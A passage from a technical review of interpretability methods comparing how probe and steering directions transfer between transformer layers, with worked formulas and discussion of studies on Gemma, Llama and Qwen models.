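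The individual terms $w_i \cdot \Delta_k$ are more informative. A researcher can calculate them by recording each layer's output before the model adds it to the stream. A term near zero means that layer $k$ added almost nothing to the gap. A large positive term may mean that the layer computed the concept from other information, or only that it amplified the signal it received. To help distinguish these cases, the researcher can remove the component along $w_i$ from every token just after layer $i$, run the remaining layers, and check whether a gap reappears at layer $j$. If it does, the later layers recovered the concept from something else in the stream.

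### Why forward and backward transfer differ

The carry-over argument does not apply to testing a later layer's direction at an earlier layer. For example, layer 20's direction may point mostly along differences that the model adds after layer 10, which are missing from layer 10's activations.

This is one source of the asymmetry in the three-layer example, and a cosine can't show it because it is the same whichever direction comes first. Take difference-of-means directions scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The formula for one cell then becomes

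$$T(i,j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_j\rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_j}\right), \qquad T(j,i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the class difference. The spread $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of layer $j$'s activations along $w_i$ within each class, and $\sigma_i$ is that of layer $i$'s activations along $w_j$. The two cells share $\cos\theta$ and nothing else.

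In the following cases, the class difference at the earlier layer is (2, 0), and all variances are 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Class difference at the later layer | Cosine | Earlier direction at later layer | Later direction at earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| (2, 31.9) | 0.06 | 0.921 | 0.535 |
| (2, 2), with variance 9 on the first axis | 0.71 | 0.681 | 0.841 |
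| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the second case, the later layers have made the class difference 16 times as long by adding signal along a new axis. They leave the old signal intact, so the earlier direction works as well as before. The later direction is nearly useless at the earlier layer because almost all of the signal it relies on hasn't been added yet. The asymmetry is reversed in the third case, where the later layers have added noise on the axis that the earlier direction relies on. Forward transfer therefore works better than backward transfer when the signal grows and the noise doesn't, but it isn't always better.

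Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive nearly the same formula for a different kind of transfer. They consider a probe that learns to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then has to do so on blue ones. If $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the difference between blue squares and blue circles, $\alpha$ is its cosine with the corresponding red difference, and $\sigma_{\text{blue}}$ is the spread of the blue samples along the red direction, the probe's error rate is approximately

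$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert\,\alpha}{2\,\sigma_{\text{blue}}}\right)$$

The denominator has 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ because the formula gives the error of a classifier with its threshold halfway between the classes, whereas AUROC compares two random texts. Yang and colleagues trained a network on synthetic data, and the formula closely tracked the measured error during training. They state the formula for contexts such as colour, not for layers, but the algebra also applies to layers because it needs only two sets of activations in the same coordinates.

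### The tuned lens

Before the recent work on single concepts, researchers measured how well whole predictions transfer between layers. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though the remaining layers added nothing. It gives sensible next-word predictions for GPT-2 but fails for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token at more than half of the layers. That would fit the carry-over argument, since the stream starts as the token's embedding.

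Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) corrected the method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer. They trained both so that applying the output step to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ gives nearly the same prediction as the full model. The offset accounts for what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix accounts for changes in how the layers represent the same information.

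They then applied the translator from each layer (the matrix and offset together) to the activations of every other layer. They defined the transfer penalty as the translator's cross-entropy loss at the new layer minus its loss at its own. Cross-entropy is higher when a prediction gives less probability to the correct next token. A low penalty means that a translator works about as well at the new layer as at its own, but not necessarily as well as the translator fitted to the new layer.

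In Pythia 12B, the penalties were low overall and lowest between nearby layers. They were also lower between layers whose activations had similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. This agrees with the variance term in the formula for one cell, but both quantities also change with the distance between layers, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of covariance. Belrose and colleagues found that covariances diverge steadily with depth and often change sharply at the final layer.

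The matrix was also asymmetric. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extremely high variance appear around the fourth layer. Translators trained on layers with these coordinates did worse on layers without them than translators trained without them did on layers that have them, possibly because a translator trained on the large values comes to rely on them. Work from 2024 on probes that classify prompts found a similar overall pattern. Transfer fell with the distance between layers, was better towards deeper layers, and was broader for non-linear probes.

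### Similar directions and similar predictions

Researchers often compare layers by the cosine between their directions, which is quick to compute and needs no test texts. But cosine ignores how the activations vary, and two directions can only be expected to give similar scores if they agree where the activations do vary. The correlation between the scores that $w_i$ and $w_j$ give to the same texts at layer $j$ is

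$$\frac{w_i^\top C_j\, w_j}{\sqrt{\left(w_i^\top C_j\, w_i\right)\left(w_j^\top C_j\, w_j\right)}}$$

where $C_j$ is the covariance matrix of the activations of all the texts at that layer. This equals the cosine if the activations vary equally in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Otherwise the two can differ a great deal.

Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the probes' scores each have a variance of 1.01 and their covariance is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so their correlation is 0.98. The correlation is high because the probes differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which barely changes from text to text.

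Cosine similarity also depends on the scale of each coordinate. Tsatsos therefore divided the activations of a base model and its successor by the base model's standard deviations before measuring how far a safety direction had rotated between the two models.

Conversely, two similar directions can separate the classes very differently if they differ along a coordinate with very high variance. Suppose the class difference at the reading layer is (2, 0), with a within-class variance of 1 on the first axis and 100 on the second. The layer's own direction, (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.921. A direction from another layer, (0.95, 0.31), has a cosine of 0.95 with it, but its component along the second axis raises the variance of its scores to more than 10, and its AUROC is only 0.66. Coordinates like the two in Pythia 12B can have this effect, and they can appear between one layer and the next.

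### Probe weights and activation patterns

The problem is worse for trained probes, because a probe may give weight to a coordinate that contains no information about the concept. Suppose the first coordinate holds the concept plus noise, while the second holds only a copy of that noise. The probe can subtract the second from the first to get a cleaner signal.

Suppose, for example, that the class means differ by (2, 0), and that within each class both coordinates have a variance of 1.1 and a covariance of 1. The Fisher discriminant then has weights proportional to (1.1, −1), so the second coordinate gets almost as much weight as the first, although the class means don't differ on it. The discriminant's AUROC is 0.999, compared with 0.911 for the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0).

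Suppose that at a later layer the network has replaced the second coordinate with unrelated noise of the same size. The class difference and both variances are unchanged, but the noise no longer cancels. The probe, which was the better direction at the extraction layer, falls to 0.841 at this layer, while the difference of means still scores 0.911.

A probe's weights therefore show how to read a concept from a layer's activations, while the difference of means shows how the activations change with the concept. One can convert the first into the second by multiplying the weights by the within-class covariance matrix. In the example,

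$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.21\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which points along the first axis, as the class difference does. If the question is whether the concept has moved between two layers, these converted patterns are a better comparison than the raw weights. If the question is whether an existing probe will work at the new layer, neither comparison replaces applying the probe and scoring it.

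### Preferences in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues report both a matrix of cosines and a matrix of transfer scores for probes that predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers. They showed the model two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which to complete. The tasks included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and prompts that many models refuse. They used the choices to fit a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks that task over others.

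They then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the residual stream. The standard split had 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for choosing how strongly to penalise large weights, and 1,000 for testing. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices, so the probes couldn't benefit from fitting noise in the training round.

The score is the Pearson correlation $r$ between predicted and measured utility. The carry-over argument still applies, but it uses the covariance between each coordinate and the utility instead of the difference between two class means. This covariance is also a sum of contributions from the layers so far.

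The probes covered 20 layers from 3% to 95% of depth. The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly through the first half of the network, reached a plateau from layer 26 to layer 35, and declined slowly to layer 59. The peak was 0.825 at layer 32 for the probe on the marker that ends the user's turn, and 0.835 at layer 29 for the probe on the token that names the assistant's role. The curve has no sudden step that would mark the layer where preferences first appear.

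The cosines divide the probes much more clearly, into two loose groups from layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59. Directions from different groups are nearly perpendicular. Within the later group, every pair has a cosine of at least 0.5, and neighbouring layers have at least 0.8. The pattern is the same at both token positions.

Predictions followed a similar pattern. From about layer 26 on, a probe trained at one layer predicted utilities at any other layer in that range nearly as well as the other layer's own probe did. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late parts of the network, whichever part they were trained on. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference vector is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. Layers 26 to 59 are "most" of the network only in the sense that they cover a little over half of its depth. The probes in these layers read much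 the same information, but their directions change considerably between layers, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.

Some of that turning may come from the training data rather than the layers. Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities and the layer 32 probe five times, leaving out a different one of their five source datasets each time. The new directions had cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original, even though the layer was the same. A cosine of 0.8 between neighbouring layers is therefore about what changing the datasets can produce within one layer. The near-zero cosines between the early and late families are too low to explain this way.

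The poor transfer from early to late layers needs an explanation, since a probe with a correlation of 0.6 at layer 2 has found a real signal, which should remain in the stream by default. Later layers may have cancelled the signal or added too much variance along the early direction. The early probe may also have relied on noise that coordinates share at its own layer but not at later ones, as in the Fisher example. The correlations alone can't distinguish these causes. One would need to measure, at every later layer, the covariance with utility and the variance along each early direction separately.

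Another experiment shows why agreement on ordinary test tasks can be misleading. Gilg and colleagues removed the layer 32 direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated this several times. The correlation barely fell on tasks from the same mixture, but on topics missing from the training set it collapsed after the first removal. Many perpendicular directions can therefore predict utilities by relying on the topics in the training set, but only the first generalises well to new topics.

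### Low cosine with useful transfer

The same study shows that directions can look unrelated and still be useful for similar predictions, though its evidence here comes from personas rather than layers. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to act as six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil persona. They measured each character's utilities and trained a probe at layer 32 for each one and for the default assistant. The average cosine between two of the seven probes was 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. But a probe trained on one persona predicted another's utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44. In every pair, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the second persona's utilities than the first persona's utilities did, so the probes weren't merely predicting the preferences of the persona they were trained on.

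Transfer between personas was also asymmetric. Within a pair, the median difference between the transfer scores one way and the other was 0.19, and the largest was 0.45, between the evil persona and the mathematician. High accuracy on its own persona did not guarantee that a probe would transfer well. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona but transferred worst, and the contrarian's was the least accurate on its own persona but transferred best.

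With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on unseen personas rose from 0.49 for probes trained on one persona to 0.71 for probes trained on four. Varied training data might also help probes transfer across layers, since a probe trained on activations from several layers at once would have to find a direction that works in all of them.

### Risk-taking directions that turn together

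In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that directions rotate much faster with depth. They built risk-taking directions in nine ways, using sources such as instructions to take risks, descriptions of thrill-seeking people, and the model's own decisions in a card game. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. For each direction, they computed the absolute cosine between its versions at different layers within a band of middle layers.

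The cosine between a concept's directions at two layers was about 0.5 when the layers were two apart, and close to the value for random vectors when they were eight apart. This happened in all four models and for every type of direction except one built from descriptions of a bold or cautious persona, which still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at a distance of 14 to 16 layers. Kocielnik and colleagues constructed this direction by averaging activations over the responses the model wrote in character, whereas most of the others came from a single token. The averaging may have removed features that change quickly with depth, but they didn't test this.

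The relations between directions at the same layer were much more stable. Directions built from similar sources resembled each other at every depth, and directions that changed the model's choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its answers to personality questionnaires. The types of direction in a pair accounted for 60% of the variation in same-layer cosines, depth for another 4.5%, and the choice of model for 0.6%. However, within a family of related directions, similarity increased with depth over the first half of the network and then levelled off.

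These findings are compatible because applying the same rotation to two vectors does not change the angle between them. They also affect how researchers should average over layers. Computing the cosine at each layer and then averaging preserves the relation between two directions, whereas averaging each direction over layers first mixes vectors that point in nearly unrelated directions. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the results of the two methods differed by a factor of about eight.

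Their depth analysis measured only cosines, so it doesn't show whether a risk-taking direction would still separate the examples eight layers later. If later layers add class differences perpendicular to the old one and remove nothing, the cosine between the old and new directions is the old length divided by the new length. If the class difference doubled in length every two layers in this way, its cosine with the original would be 0.5 after two layers and 0.06 after eight. The gap between the classes along the old direction would not change, as in the second case of the table on forward and backward transfer.

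Growth on that scale is possible, since the lengths of the raw directions in these models vary more than a hundredfold across layers. But the old direction would keep its AUROC only if the variance along it stayed low, and a larger residual stream can usually hold more noise. Henry's average cosine of 0.285 is ambiguous in the same way, because a class difference that became 3.5 times as long would produce it without any loss of the original signal.

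## Reading a concept at a layer and steering with it there

A direction can separate the examples at a layer and still not change what the model writes when a researcher adds it to the activations there. Researchers test whether the output changes by steering with the direction. They often report the results layer by layer, in tables and charts that look much like a transfer matrix, so it helps to give the possible tables separate names.

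| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading matrix | Layer that supplies the direction | Layer whose activations the direction scores | AUROC or correlation |
| Injection matrix | Layer that supplies the direction | Layer where the researcher adds it | Change in the model's behaviour |
| Propagation matrix | Layer where the researcher adds a vector | Later layer where the researcher measures the effect | Change in the activations or in a direction's score |

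The reading matrix is the transfer matrix described so far, and it is the only one that leaves the model's computation alone.

The diagonal of an injection matrix is the usual steering sweep, in which a researcher adds each layer's direction at that same layer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports such a sweep for refusal across every layer of three sizes of Llama 2, but never adds a vector at a layer other than its own. The diagonal of a propagation matrix is uninformative, because adding $\alpha$ times a unit direction raises the score along that direction by exactly $\alpha$. Half of a propagation matrix is also zero, since a change at layer 20 can't affect layer 10 within one pass through the model.

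### What an injected vector does to later layers

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $v$ to the residual stream at layer $i$. Every later layer then works on slightly different inputs. If $v$ is small enough for the response to be proportional to it, the activation at layer $j$ changes by

$$\Delta h_j \approx J_{i\to j}\,v$$

where $J_{i\to j}$ is the layer-to-layer Jacobian, a $d \times d$ matrix. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which coordinate $a$ at layer $j$ changes with coordinate $b$ at layer $i$. The score along a reading direction $w_j$ then changes by

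$$w_j \cdot (J_{i\to j}\,v) = (J_{i\to j}^\top w_j)\cdot v$$

This is one entry of a propagation matrix. The right-hand side shows that $J_{i\to j}^\top w_j$ is the layer-$i$ counterpart of the layer-$j$ reading direction $w_j$. Its dot product with a small vector injected at layer $i$ gives the change in the score at layer $j$. Among small vectors of a given length, the one in the direction of $J_{i\to j}^\top w_j$ raises that score the most.

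For example, suppose the layers between $i$ and $j$ keep both coordinates of a two-dimensional stream and add three times the first coordinate to the second:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_j = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top w_j = \begin{pmatrix}3\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $w_j$ at layer $i$ raises the later score by 1, while adding a vector of the same length along (3, 1) raises it by 3.16. The two directions have a cosine of 0.32, so steering at the earlier layer with the later layer's reading direction gives less than a third of the possible effect.

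If the layers between $i$ and $j$ were linear, $J^\top w_j$ would read the concept at layer $i$ as well as $w_j$ reads it at layer $j$, because the two sets of scores would differ only by a constant. Real layers aren't linear, so this holds only approximately.

The Jacobian also shows how the carry-over argument applies to an injected vector. For a single layer it is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the layer's own output, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) sets out. Writing $A_k$ for that derivative at layer $k$, the Jacobian over several layers is a product:

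$$J_{i\to j} = (I + A_j)\cdots(I + A_{i+1})$$

Multiplying this out gives $I$ plus terms that contain the $A_k$. The $I$ term is the injected vector, which stays in the stream by default. The other terms are the later layers' responses to it, which can be much larger.

The Jacobian has an identity term only within a single token's residual stream, because a vector added at one token can reach another only through attention. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computes its Jacobians with one token in the context, so they leave out effects between tokens.

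Jacobians vary from text to text, and researchers often average them. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, averages them over a corpus. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the method takes the vector $u$ that the model's output matrix uses to score a token, computes $J^\top u$, and scales the result to length 1 to get that token's direction at an earlier layer. In an ordinary transformer, the lens gives interpretable readings in one continuous band of middle layers, and edits along its directions have strong effects in the same band. *J-CoT* (2026) uses the same kind of direction to move an activation between layers. It expresses the activation as a mix of the first layer's token directions, then rebuilds the mix from the other layer's directions instead of copying the raw vector.

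A large push can move the activation to a region where the Jacobian is different. *FishBack* (2026), a method that steers in 30 small steps, calculates the Jacobian once at the start and reuses it. Recalculating it at every step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results, because the estimation errors were larger than the real change in the Jacobian. This supports using a fixed Jacobian for gentle steering, but doesn't show that it works for larger pushes.

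The Jacobian can also supply steering vectors without a contrast set. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand look for the unit vectors $v$ that make $Jv$ longest, which are the directions at layer $i$ that affect layer $j$ most. This takes about 15 passes through the model per pair of layers, few enough to map every pair. On seven evaluations of risky behaviour in Qwen3-14B, these vectors steered more strongly than difference-of-means vectors. Their map is a propagation matrix, but its entries can't be linked to particular concepts until someone steers with the vectors and observes the model's behaviour.

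### Why a good reader can steer badly

A probe can use any coordinate that varies with the concept, including coordinates that have no effect on later layers. Suppose two coordinates at some layer both carry the concept, with a class difference of (2, 2). The within-class variance is 0.25 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second. Only the second coordinate affects the model's output, and it reaches the output unchanged, so $J^\top u$ is (0, 1).

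| Direction at this layer | AUROC | Effect on the output per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 0.915 | 0.71 |
| $J^\top u$ | 0.760 | 1.00 |

The direction that reads the concept most accurately is the least effective for steering, because it puts nearly all its weight on the less noisy coordinate, which the model doesn't use. The model would perform better if it used that coordinate, but nothing guarantees that it will.

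A layer is good for reading a concept if the concept varies strongly there compared with the noise. For steering, the later layers must also respond to the change. Near the end of a network, few layers are left to respond, so an added vector does little more than make some tokens likelier and others less likely. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The vector at the last layer behaved much like a rule for substituting tokens and mainly affected the first token the model generated.

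### The steering sweep in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues compared reading and steering in Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model a choice of two tasks, added the preference direction to the tokens of one task, and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. They did this at 20 layers, each time using the probe trained at that layer and scaling the direction to 5% of the average length of the layer's activations.

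The steering effect rose sharply at layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35, with most of it between layers 17 and 26. The probes predicted best at layer 32 and still predicted well far past layer 35, where adding the same directions hardly changed the model's choices. At layer 23, the probability of choosing a task was about 0.01 with a 6% push against it and 0.99 with a 6% push for it. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

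These results are the diagonal of an injection matrix. Both the direction and the injection layer change from one point to the next, so the sweep can't show which of them causes the collapse, or whether layer 32's direction would steer at layer 23. The reading matrix for the same probes doesn't answer either question, because it shows only that directions from layer 26 onward predict well at one another's layers.

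Token positions probably explain the gap between layers 23 and 32. The probes read activations at the end-of-turn marker after the user's message, while the steering acted on the task tokens. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues ran the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations at that marker, and pasted them into the original run. If the marker already holds the choice, the model should switch to the other task. Pasting at a single layer almost never caused a switch up to layer 24. It did so increasingly often from layer 25 to 27, in over half of cases from layer 28 to 34, and hardly ever from layer 35 on.

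The model therefore seems to evaluate the tasks at their own tokens first, then gather the choice at the marker in the middle layers, and act on it before layer 35. Changing the task tokens after the marker has collected the choice no longer changes the answer. In terms of the Jacobian, the task tokens affect the answer through attention, and that effect ends once no later layer attends to them for the choice. The marker's contents remain readable because they stay in the residual stream. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, pasting the activations still flipped the choice 31% of the time, compared with 84% for the same tasks, so part of the information at the marker is which position to pick.

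A direction that steers a model's choices may not be necessary for making them. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from every token and found that the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with 75% to 96% staying the same. They suggest that the choice depends on many directions at once. They also raise the possibility that one direction out of 5,376 is too little to matter, but this fits poorly with the larger effect of removing random directions.

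### Accurate reading without steering in Qwen

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the same method predicted preferences accurately but barely steered the model. At layer 38, the probe's predictions correlated with measured preferences at $r$ = 0.946, compared with 0.874 at the layer used to steer Gemma. But the swing, meaning the probability of choosing a task when steered towards it minus the probability when steered away from it, was 0.06 in Qwen and 0.94 in Gemma. None of the six layers Gilg and colleagues tried did better. At layer 38, even steering up to 40 times as strongly gave swings of only 0.05 to 0.17, which did not rise steadily with strength.

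This pilot used ten pairs of tasks, which is enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the layers tested, but not to distinguish 0.06 from zero. The choice of layers is a larger problem. Gemma's steering window, layers 17 to 26, covers roughly 27% to 42% of its depth, while the Qwen scan tested no layers between 25% and 50%. If Qwen has a similar window at a similar depth, the scan could have missed it.

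Qwen-3.5-122B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Gilg and colleagues note that steering with a single direction tends to be weaker in such models. The pilot's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a very accurate probe may not yield a usable steering vector, even at the layer where the probe works best.

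### One layer's vector at other layers

Direct tests of an injection matrix's off-diagonal entries, where the source and injection layers differ, go back to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2023), which took a vector from one layer and injected it at others. The models are now old, but the experiment separates the effect of the source layer from that of the injection layer, which a steering sweep doesn't do.

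They built difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), from multiple-choice questions answered with and without the behaviour. They first added each layer's vector at its own layer and measured the effect on 50 new questions per behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours. They then added the layer 13 vector at the other layers, which fills in one row of the injection matrix.

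The vector still worked at other layers, and at some earlier ones it worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Rimsky and colleagues concluded that the vector represents the behaviour in general and isn't specific to the layer it came from. They suggested that after a certain point the model has already used the relevant information, so changing it no longer has the same effect.

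The stronger effect at earlier layers may have a simpler cause: the added vector was larger relative to the residual stream there. The stream's norm generally grows with depth, while the added vector's norm stayed fixed. Rimsky and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the strength for each layer and that this could have skewed their choice of best layer. Gilg and colleagues avoided the problem by scaling the added vector to the activations at each layer.

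Steering with each layer's own vector also worked best around layer 13, so the later layers seem to be poor places to inject either a borrowed vector or their own. The length of the stream and a change of direction don't explain the drop at layer 17 very well, because the stream grows gradually and the similarity between different layers' vectors fell more slowly in the second half of the model than in the first. As in the reading matrix, when a borrowed direction fails at a layer where the layer's own direction also fails, the result is weak evidence about transfer.

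### Predicting steering from the output matrix

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) uses the logit lens to try to predict where steering will work. The measure, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first at a given layer. Its values across all layers form the main part of what Billa calls a Linear Accessibility Profile, which can also serve as a rule for choosing a steering layer.

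The main test used 24 concepts with two possible one-word answers each, such as Europe or Asia. For each concept, Billa took the difference of means between prompts with the target answer and prompts with other answers, added it at the layer it came from, and measured the rise in the target's probability. The rank correlation across concepts between the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

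Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read and steering can't move. Among the 9 to 14 concepts per model with a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The measure therefore separates steerable concepts from unsteerable ones well, but ranks the steerable ones less reliably.

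Ordinary probes were a poor guide to the best layer for steering. A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, so its accuracy barely distinguished the layers. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer. For arithmetic, the increases were closer, at 0.113 and 0.130, so the probe's best layer was sometimes adequate for steering by chance.

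Billa explains the success of $A_{\text{lin}}$ by treating the model's readout as approximately linear. Adding $v$ then changes a token's score by about $u \cdot v$, where $u$ is the token's vector in the output matrix, so steering works if $v$ already points towards $u$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the full first-order effect is $u \cdot Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers. Billa's approximation keeps only the identity term of $J$ and drops the later layers' response to $v$. It should be most accurate near the end of the network, which is also where his vectors worked. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero up to layer 15 for all five of the concept families he studied in most detail, and the largest steering effects came at layers 22 to 24.

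Billa also added small random vectors at each layer and measured how much the output changed. Steering tended to have the least effect at the layers where the output changed most, with rank correlations from −0.73 to −0.99. Depth may explain much of this, since steering improved towards the end while sensitivity mostly fell. Still, the results illustrate why a strong response from the later layers isn't enough, because a push can change the output a lot without making the intended token more likely.

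### Function vectors

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected a similar link between the logit lens and steering but found many exceptions. He studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts with 15 correct demonstrations of the task and on prompts with 15 incorrect ones. He added the vector to the model's activations on prompts without demonstrations.

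Nadaf studied 12 tasks, with eight prompt templates each, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For every task and model, Nadaf took a vector from one template and tested it on another, giving 4,032 template pairs in total. These tests measure transfer between phrasings, not between layers. Once the task was known, the cosine between two templates' vectors added almost nothing to predictions of that transfer, which agrees with the earlier evidence that cosines are a poor substitute for testing transfer directly.

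Nadaf compared reading and steering across 72 combinations of task and model. He counted steering as successful if accuracy was above 0.10, and reading as successful if the lens placed the correct token among its top ten for more than 10% of examples at some layer.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In one of the most extreme cases, country capitals in the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens never exceeded 0.056. When the function vectors were projected through the output matrix, the top-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf concludes that the vectors act as instructions for a computation and don't point to an answer.

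### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies used vectors that do different things. Billa's vectors promote one particular token, so it makes sense to look for that token in the output matrix. A function vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, although the vector is the same in both prompts, so its effect must depend on how later layers combine it with the name of the country. The Jacobian then has to differ between the prompts, so that $Jv$ favours Paris in one and Rome in the other. An averaged Jacobian would obscure this difference, and the simple product $u \cdot v$ doesn't capture it at all.

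Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Both studies applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. Billa reports that the lens found the exact answer to 68% of geography prompts at the best layer, including prompts about capitals, while Nadaf reports at most 5.6% for capitals, even when any of the top ten tokens counted. The studies used different prompts, and a gap this large suggests a difference in phrasing or in how they matched answers to tokens. Billa had a matching problem with Mistral, whose tokenizer splits a digit into a space marker and the digit itself, and had to correct his code before arithmetic gave sensible results.

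Nadaf also used a looser test for steering than for reading. For most tasks, he counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in an output of several tokens, but counted the lens as successful only if it gave the answer as the next token. This matters most for naming a word's first letter, which has the widest gap in the study, 0.960 for steering against 0.047 for the lens. If any occurrence of that letter in the output counts as correct, a model that merely repeats the word will pass.

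After successful steering in Llama, the lens still found almost no correct first letters at any layer. At the last layer, the lens should match the model's own output step, unless the software has already normalised the activations. If they match and the correct letter isn't among the ten most likely tokens there, the model can't be about to write it as its next token, so the success must come from later tokens or from a different form of the same letter. Nadaf instead takes the result as a sign that steering in Llama and Gemma works through attention or the feed-forward blocks in a way the lens doesn't detect. In Mistral, the lens readings did change after steering, in one task from 0.012 to 0.918.

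These objections apply mainly to the ten cases where the lens failed. They don't explain the results on tasks such as past tenses and plurals, where the lens did find the answers, but only in late layers. In Llama, the answers became readable at layers 28 to 32, while steering worked best at layers 2 to 8. Nadaf's separate patching experiments point to layers 12 to 18, which doesn't fit well with the steering results, but both ranges are well before the layers where the lens can read the answers.

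Function vectors contradict the broader form of Billa's claim, that difference-of-means steering fails at layers where the concept can't be decoded with the output matrix. They are also differences of means, and they work at such layers. A low lens score near the end of a network is good evidence that steering towards a particular token will fail. At an early layer it is weak evidence, because most of the computation that could turn the vector into an answer happens in later layers.

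## Rules for choosing a transfer layer

"Peak transfer layer" can mean the layer with the best score in one row of a transfer matrix, in one column, among the row averages, or on the diagonal. These definitions give different answers in the three-layer example.

| Meaning | Where the highest value lies | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Best reading layer for one direction | In a row | For layer 1's direction, layers 1 and 2 tie at 0.921. The other two directions score highest at their own layers. |
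| Best source for one reading layer | In a column | Each layer's own direction |
| Best source on average | Among the row averages, leaving out the diagonal | Layer 2, with 0.887 against 0.711 for the other two |
| Best own-layer score | On the diagonal | Layer 3, with 0.983 |

Two papers could therefore report different peak transfer layers, 2 and 3, from the same matrix. In this example, the maximum of each column falls on the diagonal because the classes have the same spread in every direction, so the difference of means is the best possible direction at its own layer. In real data, a direction from another layer can have the highest score in a column, for example if that layer has less noise.

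The row average depends on which layers it covers. Suppose the network had nine late layers identical to layer 3 instead of one. Layer 3's direction would then have a higher average over the other ten layers than layer 2's (0.929 against 0.924), although it would still do no better than chance at layer 1. If a direction has to work at every layer, its lowest score is a better guide. The lowest score is 0.841 for layer 2's direction and 0.500 for those of layers 1 and 3.

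The average also favours source layers in the middle of the network, because they are closer to the other layers. In a network of 21 layers, layer 11 is 5.5 layers away from the others on average, while layer 1 is 10.5 layers away. If transfer fell with distance in the same way for every layer, layer 11 would have the best average whatever the concept. Comparing sources at equal distances avoids this problem.

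### Matching the rule to the purpose

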